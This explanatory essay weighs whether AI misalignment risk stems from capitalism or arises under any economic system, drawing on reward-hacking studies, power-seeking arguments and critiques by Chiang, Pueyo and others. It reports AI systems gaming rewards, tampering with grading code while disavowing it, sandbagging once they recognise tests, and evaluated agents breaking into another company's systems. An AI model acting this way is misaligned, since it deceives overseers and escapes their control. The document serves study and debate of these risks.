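# Does AI misalignment risk depend on the economic system that develops AI?

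## What misalignment risk and economic system mean

Misalignment risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes a catastrophe because it pursues goals that its developer did not intend and would not endorse. The worst outcome researchers discuss is a permanent loss of human control. Some critics of capitalism attribute this risk to the profit motive and to competition between companies. Others reply that any society able to build such systems would face the same risk, whoever owned the computers. The dispute concerns both machines and institutions, and people on both sides use "misalignment" and "economic system" in more than one sense.

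The size of the risk is also disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, records opinions ranging from "implausible" to a real possibility of human extinction. According to the report, loss of control depends on three conditions: AI systems must be able to undermine human oversight, they must tend to use that ability, and they must be deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. An economic system might affect any, all, or none of these conditions.

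### Misalignment and proxies

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, shifting towards whatever raised its numerical reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect their real aim, finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

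The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal. A system can maximise a proxy without reaching the goal. The program had not malfunctioned, and the agent collected points because training rewarded them.

The agent had no idea what a race was, but in many cases ignorance does not explain this behavior in newer systems, which can describe the goal correctly and still pursue the proxy. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes how o3, an OpenAI language model, tampered with the code that graded its programming tasks so that it would receive top marks. After one such plan, METR's staff asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

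*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out definitions of misalignment that disagree about whose intentions count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith means unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". If a landlord commissions a program to raise rents as far as tenants can bear, and it does so, the program is aligned on Carlsmith's definition but may well be misaligned on Ngo and Bales's. Anyone who adopts the broader definition and also thinks that capitalism rewards undesirable things has already settled, by definition, much of the question of whether misalignment risk depends on the economic system.

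*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) calls a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. Misalignment in the narrow sense is a failure to do so, and this definition leaves open whether the risk depends on the economic system. The rent program belongs to a separate category, owner-serving AI, which does what its owner wants and harms others by doing so.

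### From wrong goals to loss of control

A boat going round in circles is a long way from a catastrophe. Three ideas are supposed to cover the distance.

One is that training can instil wrong goals. This can happen when the reward is a bad proxy, as in the boat race, but also when the reward is exactly right. In an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles with skill but headed for the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot rather than the coin, and during training the two aims had led to the same behaviour. The remedy in this case was simple. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent went for the coin wherever it lay, once training had scattered coins over the last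 fifth of the level.

Thorstad doubts that such cases scale up. He argues that small programs misgeneralise, but that models trained on nearly all written knowledge understand what people mean. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine is told to cure cancer quickly, so it gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused on sound moral grounds. Its refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the o3 model METR tested also disavowed cheating when asked but still cheated. However, METR calls the cheating it saw fairly benign and easy to spot, and none of it comes near the degree of misalignment that a catastrophe would require.

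An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of another goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the standard illustration that you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead. Whatever its final goal, an agent will do better if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goals, and if it has more resources. Most of these advantages are forms of power. This raises the worry that capable agents with many different final goals would resist shutdown and gather power even though nobody had asked them to. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

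How much follows from it is contested. Thorstad separates three claims that often pass for one:

- Power would help with many goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity for good.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, he remarks, and he still does not rob banks, because he has other values too. He finds no argument that establishes the last claim. Tarsney is friendlier to the idea. He models an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals, treats those goals as a random draw, and concludes that power is indeed useful by default, so that the thesis contains "an element of truth". But he also proves that no measure of power can rank every set of options, so in many situations the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case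 that worries people. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats the thesis as conditional, something for researchers to measure in actual models. (RLVR is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.)

Wrong goals are also hard to detect, because models' internal workings are difficult to interpret and a system with bad aims would have reason to hide them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models produce different outputs when they identify a test, and some score lower on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would bring restrictions. METR warns that if developers punish the cheating they catch, training may favour cheating they cannot catch.

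Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of such behaviour, covering models up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and not the likelihood of loss of control. Most of the studies used artificial settings. The evidence was slightly against models recognising their own situation, because the positive results might reflect memorised text. However, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites several studies in which models have become better at hiding misalignment and at recognising tests.

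In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of an independent scientific panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and the immediate lesson it drew was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity.

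On the panel's account, agents can acquire their own goals from current training methods, but people and organisations with budgets and deadlines were responsible for the weak defences. Economics is therefore relevant to the second part of the diagnosis. One of the six premises in Carlsmith's version of the whole argument likewise concerns incentives to build such systems.

### The four parts of an economic system

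An economic system is a set of rules on four matters:

- **Ownership**: who owns productive assets, which for AI means chips, data centres and trained models.
- **Coordination**: whether producers respond to prices and customers or to a plan.
- **Reward**: what producers gain by, whether profit, a met target, a research grant or a military advantage.
- **Stopping power**: who can halt a project, such as a board, a court, a regulator, a ministry or a ruling party.

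"Capitalism" usually means a combination of private ownership, market coordination and reward by profit. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, a state agency set targets and ministries broke them down into orders for each enterprise. Real economies mix features of both systems, and so do AI developers. Large corporations plan internally, much as a ministry would, and the United States ran much of its economy by government plan during both world wars.

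| Developer | Ownership | Coordination | Reward | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control, with large outside investors | Market | Revenue, fresh investment, technical lead | Its board, the nonprofit, US state and federal authorities |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with outside investors; a trust with no financial stake can choose most directors | Market | Revenue, fresh investment, technical lead | Its board, the trust, US state and federal authorities |
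| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company | Corporate budget inside, market outside | Value to Alphabet's products, scientific standing | Alphabet's management and controlling shareholders, regulators |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund | Market, alongside state industrial policy | Users, technical standing, official favour | Its founder, the Chinese party-state |
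| Apertus, a Swiss language model | Two public universities and a national computing centre | Public budgets and grants | Open publication, scientific standing | The universities and their public funders |
| Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory | Federal government; a contractor runs the site | Government plan and budget | Working weapons, contract fees | Department of Energy, Congress, the president |

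(A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.)

Sorting these six into "capitalist" and "not capitalist" loses most of the information in the table. DeepSeek and Anthropic are both private companies selling in a market, yet the people who could shut them down have almost nothing in common. Los Alamos is in the largest capitalist economy, but it is owned by the state and pursues no profit from its weapons, though a contractor collects a fee for running it. A critic who objects to shareholders is objecting to ownership, while one who objects to a race, in which developers cut safety effort because they fear that a rival will get there first, is objecting to coordination and reward. Two governments could race in this way just as two firms could.

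### Three versions of the claim

People who connect AI risk with capitalism may mean that capitalism creates the risk, or that it increases a risk that exists anyway. Their opponents think the economic system makes little difference. These three views lead to different predictions.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) offers one wording of the claim that capitalism creates the risk: "The real danger may not be AI, but the economic system". If that is strictly true, misaligned goals should appear under commercial pressure and disappear without it. Good evidence would be faults that track revenue and are absent in a laboratory with no investors, product or rival.

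The boat race is weak evidence against the strict claim, since a nonprofit built the agent and no customer cared about the score. METR's results also count against it. Cheating annoys users, so developers had a commercial reason to remove it, yet METR still found it in models from several companies. A defender can fairly answer that a boat in a lagoon harms nobody, and that only a rush for profit would lead anyone to build a powerful system with such a flaw. But that defender has conceded that the flaw arises without capitalism. The rest of the claim then depends on whether any other kind of society would build powerful AI at all.

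A weaker claim is that capitalism increases the risk. O'Neill and colleagues write that advanced AI may pose "a much greater danger" in an economy that aims at endless growth than in one that aims at enough for all, which allows for some danger in both. Evidence for this claim would show flaws everywhere, but less testing time, less safety spending and looser limits on what AI systems may do as competition increases. The best test would follow one developer through a change in its incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* outlines the mechanism, noting that those who deploy AI may face pressure to cut safeguards that cost money or time. But it lists strategic pressure alongside economic incentives, and strategic pressure can exist without a market.

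Theory alone does not settle whether markets raise or lower misalignment risk. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, which raises the risk of a loss that falls on everyone. Prices restrain the agents, because diversion makes the remaining useful computing more valuable in production. The shared risk weakens that restraint, because the loss would reduce the return to production more than the agent's reward from diversion. Depending on the parameter values, the economy can settle at low or high diversion. Diversion is low in Pinter's central case, but the parameter values came from asking AI models for plausible ones, which is weak support. The model also assumes that the agents' aims are already misaligned, so it can help show whether markets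 increase the risk but not whether they create it.

If the economic system makes little difference, similar training should produce similar flaws under any owner, and state or university developers should take about the same risks as companies do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) partly tests this, although ownership was not its subject. It uses eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended, such as logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. Every leading model tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. The paper also compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (its Qwen models), the French company Mistral and the American nonprofit Ai2 (its OLMo models). The rate of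 this behavior rose in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent.

The nonprofit's pair showed the smallest rise, more likely because its starting model had already learned from the outputs of other reasoning models than because of the developer's ownership. The same study found wide differences between companies of much the same type. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, gamed most often, and two of Anthropic's Claude models least often. So a developer's choices matter a good deal, even where ownership explains little about those choices. The study examined flaws in finished models, so it doesn't measure how much risk a developer will accept in releasing one.

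All six developers in the table work in a single world economy, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their economic systems. DeepSeek faces American rivals, and the Swiss universities train on chips from a profit-making supplier and use methods that companies devised. If competition among some developers sets the pace for all of them, comparing them will understate the economic system's effect on risk. Cases from before the current AI race, or from economies that limited the role of markets, partly avoid this problem, but few of them involve AI as capable as today's.

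## The argument that the danger comes from capitalism

Critics who trace the danger of AI to capitalism mostly write essays, and they seldom lay out their reasoning step by step. Pieced together from several of them, it comes to this:

1. Companies build AI for profit and growth.
2. AI systems take on the aims of the economy that builds them.
3. Competition punishes any company that slows down to be careful.
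4. A different economy would therefore remove most of the danger.

Few people would dispute the claim about profit and growth, at least for the big American developers, which sell products and need new investment regardless of the commitments in their founding documents. The rest of the argument is disputed. Several writers quoted in support of it accept only part of it, and the most famous of them doubts that superintelligent AI is a real threat.

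### Chiang's corporations

The best-known version comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation so that it can cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies already behave like this. They try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, and they pay little attention to what they break on the way. He wrote that the people who run corporations, like most adults, can stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, but capitalism does not reward them for it and pushes them to replace their own idea of "good" with whatever the market decides.

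Chiang's claim is about companies, and he does not extend it to machines. He considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a poorly defined idea, and thinks people could just as well picture a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in abstract proofs. The market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon worries him far more. He later wrote a *New Yorker* article against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang found the idea less plausible the more he examined its assumptions. In the 2017 essay, Chiang asked companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but did not call for an end to it.

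The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2018 with a Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations resemble dangerous AI. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, he wrote, and each neglects most of what people value, as a future AI might well do. But he argued that this resemblance is no evidence that dangerous AI is imaginary, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars is no evidence that fusion plants will never be built.

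Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed that Chiang was using the fear of AI to talk about capitalism. But Chiang wrote that the fears need not "reflect a real threat", so Alexander was responding to a claim in the essay. If these readers are right, the essay offers no evidence either way on whether capitalism causes misalignment.

Alexander's list also matters for the causal claim because it includes politics. If the trouble comes from any process that pushes hard on one measure and neglects the rest, an economy under elected officials has a version of it too. Chiang hoped that a truly intelligent machine would see that nobody benefits from a planet of strawberries. Alexander replied that the people who make up Facebook know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. OpenAI's o3 disavowed cheating but still cheated,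 which suggests that machines can have the same gap between knowledge and motive.

In 2021 Chiang went further on the podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*, in a passage reprinted on kottke.org. "Most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", he said. He asked how much people would fear a new technology if the whole world ran on the principles of Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought the answer was "much, much less than we do now", though he added that not all technology would become benign.

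Denmark has private companies, a stock exchange and competitive markets, so Chiang's counterfactual mainly changes who bears the loss when a machine replaces a worker. His examples are layoffs, harder lives and firms cutting costs, and the Danish model is a good answer to these. It would not stop an AI agent in a Danish laboratory from learning to exploit its reward, as one boat-racing agent did when it circled a lagoon to collect points instead of finishing the race.

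In 2025 the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the *Financial Times* that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment and a huge rise in profits. He concluded, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". O'Neill and colleagues quote him directly after stating that the real danger may be the economic system. But Hinton was talking about jobs and the distribution of income, and in his example the machines do exactly what their owners want. In his blog post *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks people to keep the two kinds of problem apart.

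### Pueyo's thought experiment

Critics who argue that capitalism would cause a catastrophe, not just that it resembles one, need to explain how. Salvador Pueyo, who draws on ecology as well as economics, proposes a mechanism in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). He imagines superintelligence arriving under neoliberal policy, by which he means that governments create and support markets and otherwise stay out of the way. In his scenario, politics no longer restrains firms, and technical difficulty no longer limits production because machines have solved nearly every engineering problem. He also assumes that researchers have already solved the technical side of giving a machine the right goals.

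What drives the story is selection. Firms that keep more of their earnings can invest more and grow faster, so over time the economy comes to consist of firms that behave as if growth were their purpose. No programmer has to choose that goal. For all firms together, Pueyo breaks the earnings down roughly like this:

*retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − net taxes*

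He then asks what happens to each item when selection runs without brakes.

Pueyo argues that wages will fall. Firms already use AI to target advertising, and he expects far subtler manipulation of people's emotions, until they are addicted to both consuming and working and accept wages that only just keep them alive. Wages would fall to zero if machines did all the work more cheaply, but he does not assume that machines will be cheaper, because they need scarce minerals while human bodies are made of common materials. He thinks senior managers are in more danger of being replaced than labourers, because their work is mental.

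The argument's most surprising step is that owners lose too. A firm that pays dividends to households has less left for growth than one that pays none, so the surviving firms are those with no effective human owner or those that belong to other firms. Investors might once have justified their income by deciding where capital should go, but Pueyo notes that automated systems already accounted for between half and two thirds of US share trading.

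Governments in this world exist to serve markets. They negotiate taxes with firms and use the new technology for surveillance and coercion. Since people have almost no income, firms sell mainly to other firms, which buy in order to grow. Production becomes extremely efficient, but firms spend the savings on more production, which economists call the rebound effect, so the environment is no better off. In the end, people are "either absent or exploited for no purpose".

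Pueyo argues that even in such a rich world, a tiny share of output might not make everyone comfortable. Suppose the growth is mostly in virtual goods, while food still depends on land and energy that firms also want. The firms' bids for land and energy then raise food prices, and a tiny share of total output buys very little food.

Pueyo's remedy is degrowth, a planned move away from the pursuit of growth towards sufficiency and sharing. It need not mean full central planning. Firms would publish a "common good balance sheet" that scores how they treat workers and the environment, and possibly how dangerous their software is. Customers and public bodies would use the scores to decide whom to buy from, so selection would favour firms that score well. Because nobody is safe in his thought experiment, Pueyo hopes some of the rich will see that they need this change as much as anyone. He admits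 that it would still be hard to decide democratically how far to develop AI.

Pueyo's thought experiment shows how people could lose control of an economy even if every machine worked as its makers intended, and that possibility deserves more attention than it gets. It cannot show that capitalism produces misaligned machines, because Pueyo assumes from the start that the machines are aligned. He says the system might change unpredictably and produce the hostile machines that other writers fear, but he leaves such changes out of the scenario.

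Pueyo's argument also depends heavily on the assumption that current limits on firms will fail. In existing capitalist countries, shareholders can dismiss managers who never pay them, and parliaments can tax profits. Pueyo expects both limits to disappear. He argues that globalisation makes it hard to take power back from markets, and that people living off the profits of automated firms would be like parasites on a stronger host, but without the fast breeding that lets parasites in nature survive. This is an analogy from ecology, and it comes with no estimate of how quickly selection would work or how strong a law would have to be to stop it. It is also not obvious that the process needs private firms, since rival states that spent less on their citizens and more on machines might also outlast the others.

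### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill and colleagues defend all four claims. They work in post-growth economics, which rejects the pursuit of rising GDP in wealthy countries. They argue that an economy at odds with human wellbeing and the environment is unlikely to produce AI that serves either, and they call this the "economic alignment problem."

Their central proposal is satisficing, or aiming for enough. A satisficing economy would meet several minimum standards at once and push no single goal to the extreme. Exceeding one standard would not make up for missing another. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner ring marks the basic needs that everyone should be able to meet and whose outer ring marks what the planet can bear. They would also cap resources, for instance by limiting the energy that data centres may use or the computing power available for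 AI. They prefer specialised tools to agents that act by themselves. AI would become a global commons governed by many overlapping bodies. Nonprofits under collective ownership could take over the main laboratories, or governments could run AI research jointly, as they do physics research at CERN.

Parts of this argument rest on evidence. Its proponents show how fast AI is growing, with training compute for leading models doubling every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. They also cite research on the rebound effect and give reasons to think that an economy of companies racing each other will neglect people who cannot pay.

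Other parts of the argument are only asserted, including the step that matters most for misalignment. They write that developing AI in a growth economy could go badly wrong because "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", but they describe no training method that would have this effect and cite no experiment in which it happened. They cite Pueyo for the claim that building human-level AI under neoliberal capitalism could be a recipe for disaster, but the machines Pueyo describes have no technical alignment problem. The studies they cite in favour of cooperatives and nonprofits cover people's needs and the environment, not whether such organisations test software more carefully. They conclude that the risks would be much lower in a post-growth economy mainly by listing what that economy would be like once the reform had succeeded: its aims would be good, the race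 between companies would ease, and strong policies would share the benefits.

Their best argument about machines, as opposed to economies, is about satisficing. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns all available matter, people included, into paperclips. They suggest that a machine with the task of getting humanity into the Doughnut is less likely to end that way than one that has to maximise GDP. That seems right, since a goal with an upper limit gives less reason to consume everything. But somebody still has to measure whether the machine has met the standards, and a machine that can tamper with a score it is meant to maximise can also tamper with that measurement. An agent trying to be as sure as possible of staying above a threshold may also gather far more resources than the threshold requires. And either a profit-making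 company or a cooperative could build either kind of machine.

### Whether machines take on the aims of their economy

The claim that AI systems take on the aims of their economy fits poorly with the fear of misalignment. If training reliably gave an AI the aims of the greedy firm that built it, the AI would serve its owner, and somebody would still control it. Misalignment in the narrow sense means that training fails to give the AI its developer's aims. A company trying to build an AI that maximises profit may fail for the same reasons as a charity trying to build an AI nurse.

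Commercial pressure does affect how models behave. Schneier complains that popular systems flatter their users and answer confidently without evidence because developers train them to please. But the model has not acquired the company's aim. The company wants revenue and uses people's approval as an imperfect proxy for it, and the model learns flattery, which is in turn an imperfect match for approval.

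Suppose a country has carried out every reform on O'Neill's list. A hospital cooperative there trains an agent to shorten the wait for surgery and rewards it whenever the average wait falls. The agent learns to remove patients from the waiting list after one missed phone call. Nobody makes a profit, and any citizens' assembly would approve of the goal of shorter waits. The cooperative could choose a better reward, but the coin experiment showed that even a correct reward does not guarantee the right aim. The calculation that adjusts the program does not take into account the good intentions of its trainers or their society.

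A defender could answer this with Pueyo's idea of selection, arguing that even if training is unreliable, firms keep the machines that earn money and discard the others, so the remaining machines will act as if they wanted growth. Selection may well remove machines whose faults show up in the accounts. But it would also keep a machine that had some other aim and earned money while people watched it, which is the case researchers worry about most. The same problem would arise if machines were selected by an index of wellbeing instead of profit.

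A better society might still catch more of its mistakes. It might test its hospital agent for another year, or keep a person in charge of the list, because no rival was about to take its patients. If so, the difference comes from the lack of competitive pressure, and the argument has to rest on how competition affects caution.

### Rivals without shareholders

The critics' argument about competition is stronger, because it holds however machines get their aims. A company that spends longer on tests releases its product later and may lose customers and investors to one that does not. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this kind of case in 2024 in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, and published long extracts in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, in his newsletter Obsolete. Unlike Chiang, he takes the possibility of human extinction seriously.

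Lovely writes that an obedient machine able to do nearly any human job would be "the worker capitalists dream of", since it takes no breaks, joins no union and draws no wages. He argues that by the time a model was powerful enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. Companies already persist with risky products against the public's wishes, and the more a product earns, the harder it is to make them stop.

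A reader replied to Lovely online that none of this was unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, had serious accidents, and in 1980 spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. The reader added that the Chinese state wants rapid progress in AI for reasons of security, control and national rivalry, which would remain if markets were abolished. Another commenter argued that capitalism leads to faster development because people can expect to earn income from owning computers. The reader agreed, but doubted that the difference was large enough to justify focusing on the economic system.

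Lovely acknowledged that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point to him in an interview, that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build human-level AI. Lovely answered that he had tried to describe the world as it is and wasn't claiming much about a wholly different one. But he thought governments had weaker motives than firms. A firm could make vast profits by replacing its workers with machines, while a government has to balance growth and military advantage against stability, popular support and its standing abroad, some of which mass automation threatens. He also treated the risk of catastrophe as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to incur it. Firms tend to pass such costs on to the public, while governments are more likely to pay to prevent them.

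This is persuasive for harms that stay inside a country. If automation puts a third of the workforce out of work, the government has to deal with the unemployed, and the company that sold the software does not. But a loss of human control would harm the whole world, and a government would bear only its own country's share. It would have much the same incentive to ignore harm to foreigners as a firm has to ignore harm to the public. Lovely's own list includes military advantage, which matters more once a hostile state has the same technology.

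The Soviet case is evidence against the view that private ownership is the source of the danger. It is weaker evidence against Pueyo and O'Neill, who mainly criticize growth, because Soviet planners pursued growth as eagerly as any company. A defender of the argument can add that the Soviet Union was racing against a capitalist power that set the pace. That may be partly true, but it makes the argument very hard to test, since no large industrial country has ever given up growth, let alone done so without armed rivals.

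The remedies face the same difficulty. A single country that adopted sufficiency would still share the planet with countries that had not, so Pueyo's reforms begin with the terms of international trade and integration, and O'Neill's AI commons is global. Either plan would require rival governments to agree on limits and verify compliance. But governments able to do that could also cap the computing power used to train AI, without giving up shareholders or growth targets. Pueyo would probably reply that governments which depend on markets will never sign such a cap. In that case capitalism is dangerous because it blocks an agreement, and its critics would have to show that the influence of companies does more to prevent one than distrust between governments.

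## Which steps of the misalignment argument hold under any economic system

People who argue about capitalism and AI rarely say which step of the misalignment argument they dispute. Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, to estimate how large the risk was. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so readers can change one and see how much the overall estimate changes. He did not sort the premises by economic cause, but his reasons for each one provide most of the information needed to do so.

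### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns advanced agents, meaning machines with three properties. They outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also model the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having more power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is not an advanced agent because it models only a Go board.

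All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, about the same premises. Carlsmith compares their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

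| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Advanced agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% | Mainly technical |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | Incentives, with a technical part |
| Alignment difficulty | Agents that will not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | Mixed, with a technical core |
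| Failure after deployment | Some deployed agents seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Mixed, mostly incentives |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | Mixed |
| Catastrophe | That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% | Neither: a judgement of value |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives his total:

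*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05*

That is about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent, in a note that gave no new figures for the separate premises. He asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. His low and high guesses for each premise gave totals of about 1 percent and about 40 percent, and he says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent "depending on my mood".

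The superforecasters' overall figure was 1 percent, and Carlsmith says he moved only somewhat towards it. They were more worried than he was about feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty, where their figures multiply to about 42 percent against his 21. But their figures for failure after deployment and disempowerment multiply to just over 1 percent, against his 26. Their low total therefore comes from expecting people to avoid or contain the worst failures, the steps where institutions have the largest role, and not from expecting engineers to find alignment easy.

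### Where incentives enter

The feasibility step is mainly technical. Carlsmith's figure is based partly on a model by Ajeya Cotra, which uses the human brain as a guide to how much computing the task needs and extends current trends in machine learning. An economy can bring the date forward or push it back by spending more or less on chips, but the amount of computing the task needs does not depend on who owns them.

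Carlsmith's incentives premise doesn't belong wholly to economics, because he uses the word "incentives" broadly. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, then on his usage there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. He thinks advanced agents are likely mostly because planning is useful for so many tasks. Training an agent may also be the cheapest way to automate tasks that don't strictly need one, and planning might emerge unintentionally in a system trained hard for something else. The useful tasks he has in mind include selling products, running experiments and reaching military goals, so a health ministry or an army would have much the same incentive to build agents as a company.

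Carlsmith's 20 percent doubt about this premise is also partly about engineering, since collections of specialised programs might do the work without an advanced agent. O'Neill and colleagues would like society to choose such tools deliberately, and a society that could enforce the choice would make the premise less likely to hold. Carlsmith points out that it would give up some usefulness, and a government that feared its neighbours would presumably feel that loss most.

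Alignment is difficult mainly for technical reasons. Current methods search for a system that does well on some measure of behaviour, and the engineers neither set its objectives directly nor understand them well. This is how an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the coin's usual spot instead, and the explanation doesn't depend on who owns the system. But the premise also requires the faulty agent to look attractive to deploy, and that depends on what the people in charge stand to gain.

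Carlsmith's own figures suggest how much it depends on that. In an appendix he restates the argument without the incentives premise and lowers alignment difficulty from 40 percent to 35, because a faulty agent is less likely to look attractive where incentives are weak. If alignment difficulty has a probability of 40 percent when incentives are strong, which happens 80 percent of the time, and some unknown probability *x* when they are weak, then

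*0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × x = 0.35*

and *x* is 15 percent. Carlsmith does not draw this out, and subtracting one rounded guess from another gives a shaky answer. Still, a fall from 40 percent to something like 15 would be large for a premise that people usually treat as pure engineering.

Failure after deployment depends most on human decisions. Profit is one of seven things that Carlsmith says might tempt a decision-maker to deploy a dangerous system. The others are power, the chance to solve social problems, prestige, the thrill of scientific progress, the need to keep up with a competitor and the wish to stop somebody else deploying first. He imagines scientists who have engineered chimpanzees cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimps design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimps would seize power if they saw a chance. Even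 people who knew this would be tempted to give them more to do during a pandemic or if a rival country were pulling ahead.

Markets also provide some restraint. Companies lose customers when their products misbehave, and they fear lawsuits and regulators. Drug companies gain a lot by being first to sell a treatment, yet Carlsmith sees no race to the bottom on safety there, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised minimum standards. Abolishing profit would remove one of the seven pulls, but it might also remove some of these restraints unless the new system replaced them.

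A decision-maker who feels none of these pulls can still deploy a dangerous system by mistake. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguish developers who fail to recognise that a system is misaligned, or how powerful it is, from developers who knowingly release such a system. They classify unsafe development races separately, as a hazardous social condition. They also quote Jason Matheny, who in 2007 called extinction risks market failures because a person who pays to reduce them gets no noticeable benefit. In the same passage, Matheny complained that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration, so he did not present government as an easy solution.

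Whether failures grow into disempowerment depends partly on two technical matters, how fast AI improves and how well a misaligned agent can hide. It also depends on whether people respond in time. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and that societies have declined to clone human beings. A similar reaction to early AI failures could be enough to prevent disempowerment. It would be harder if careful methods cost more than risky ones, because careful developers would then fall behind. The last premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is a judgement about how bad it would be for machines to take power from humanity against its will, and it holds or fails regardless of the economic system.

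### A worked example

Suppose that a different economy lowered the incentives premise from 80 percent to 50, and failure after deployment from 65 percent to 40. Both new figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them. The product becomes

*0.65 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.02*

The risk falls from about 5 percent to about 2, a cut of a little over 60 percent. This fits the view that capitalism increases the risk, but anyone who thinks capitalism creates the risk has to explain the remaining 2 percent. That risk remains because the example leaves feasibility, alignment difficulty and disempowerment unchanged.

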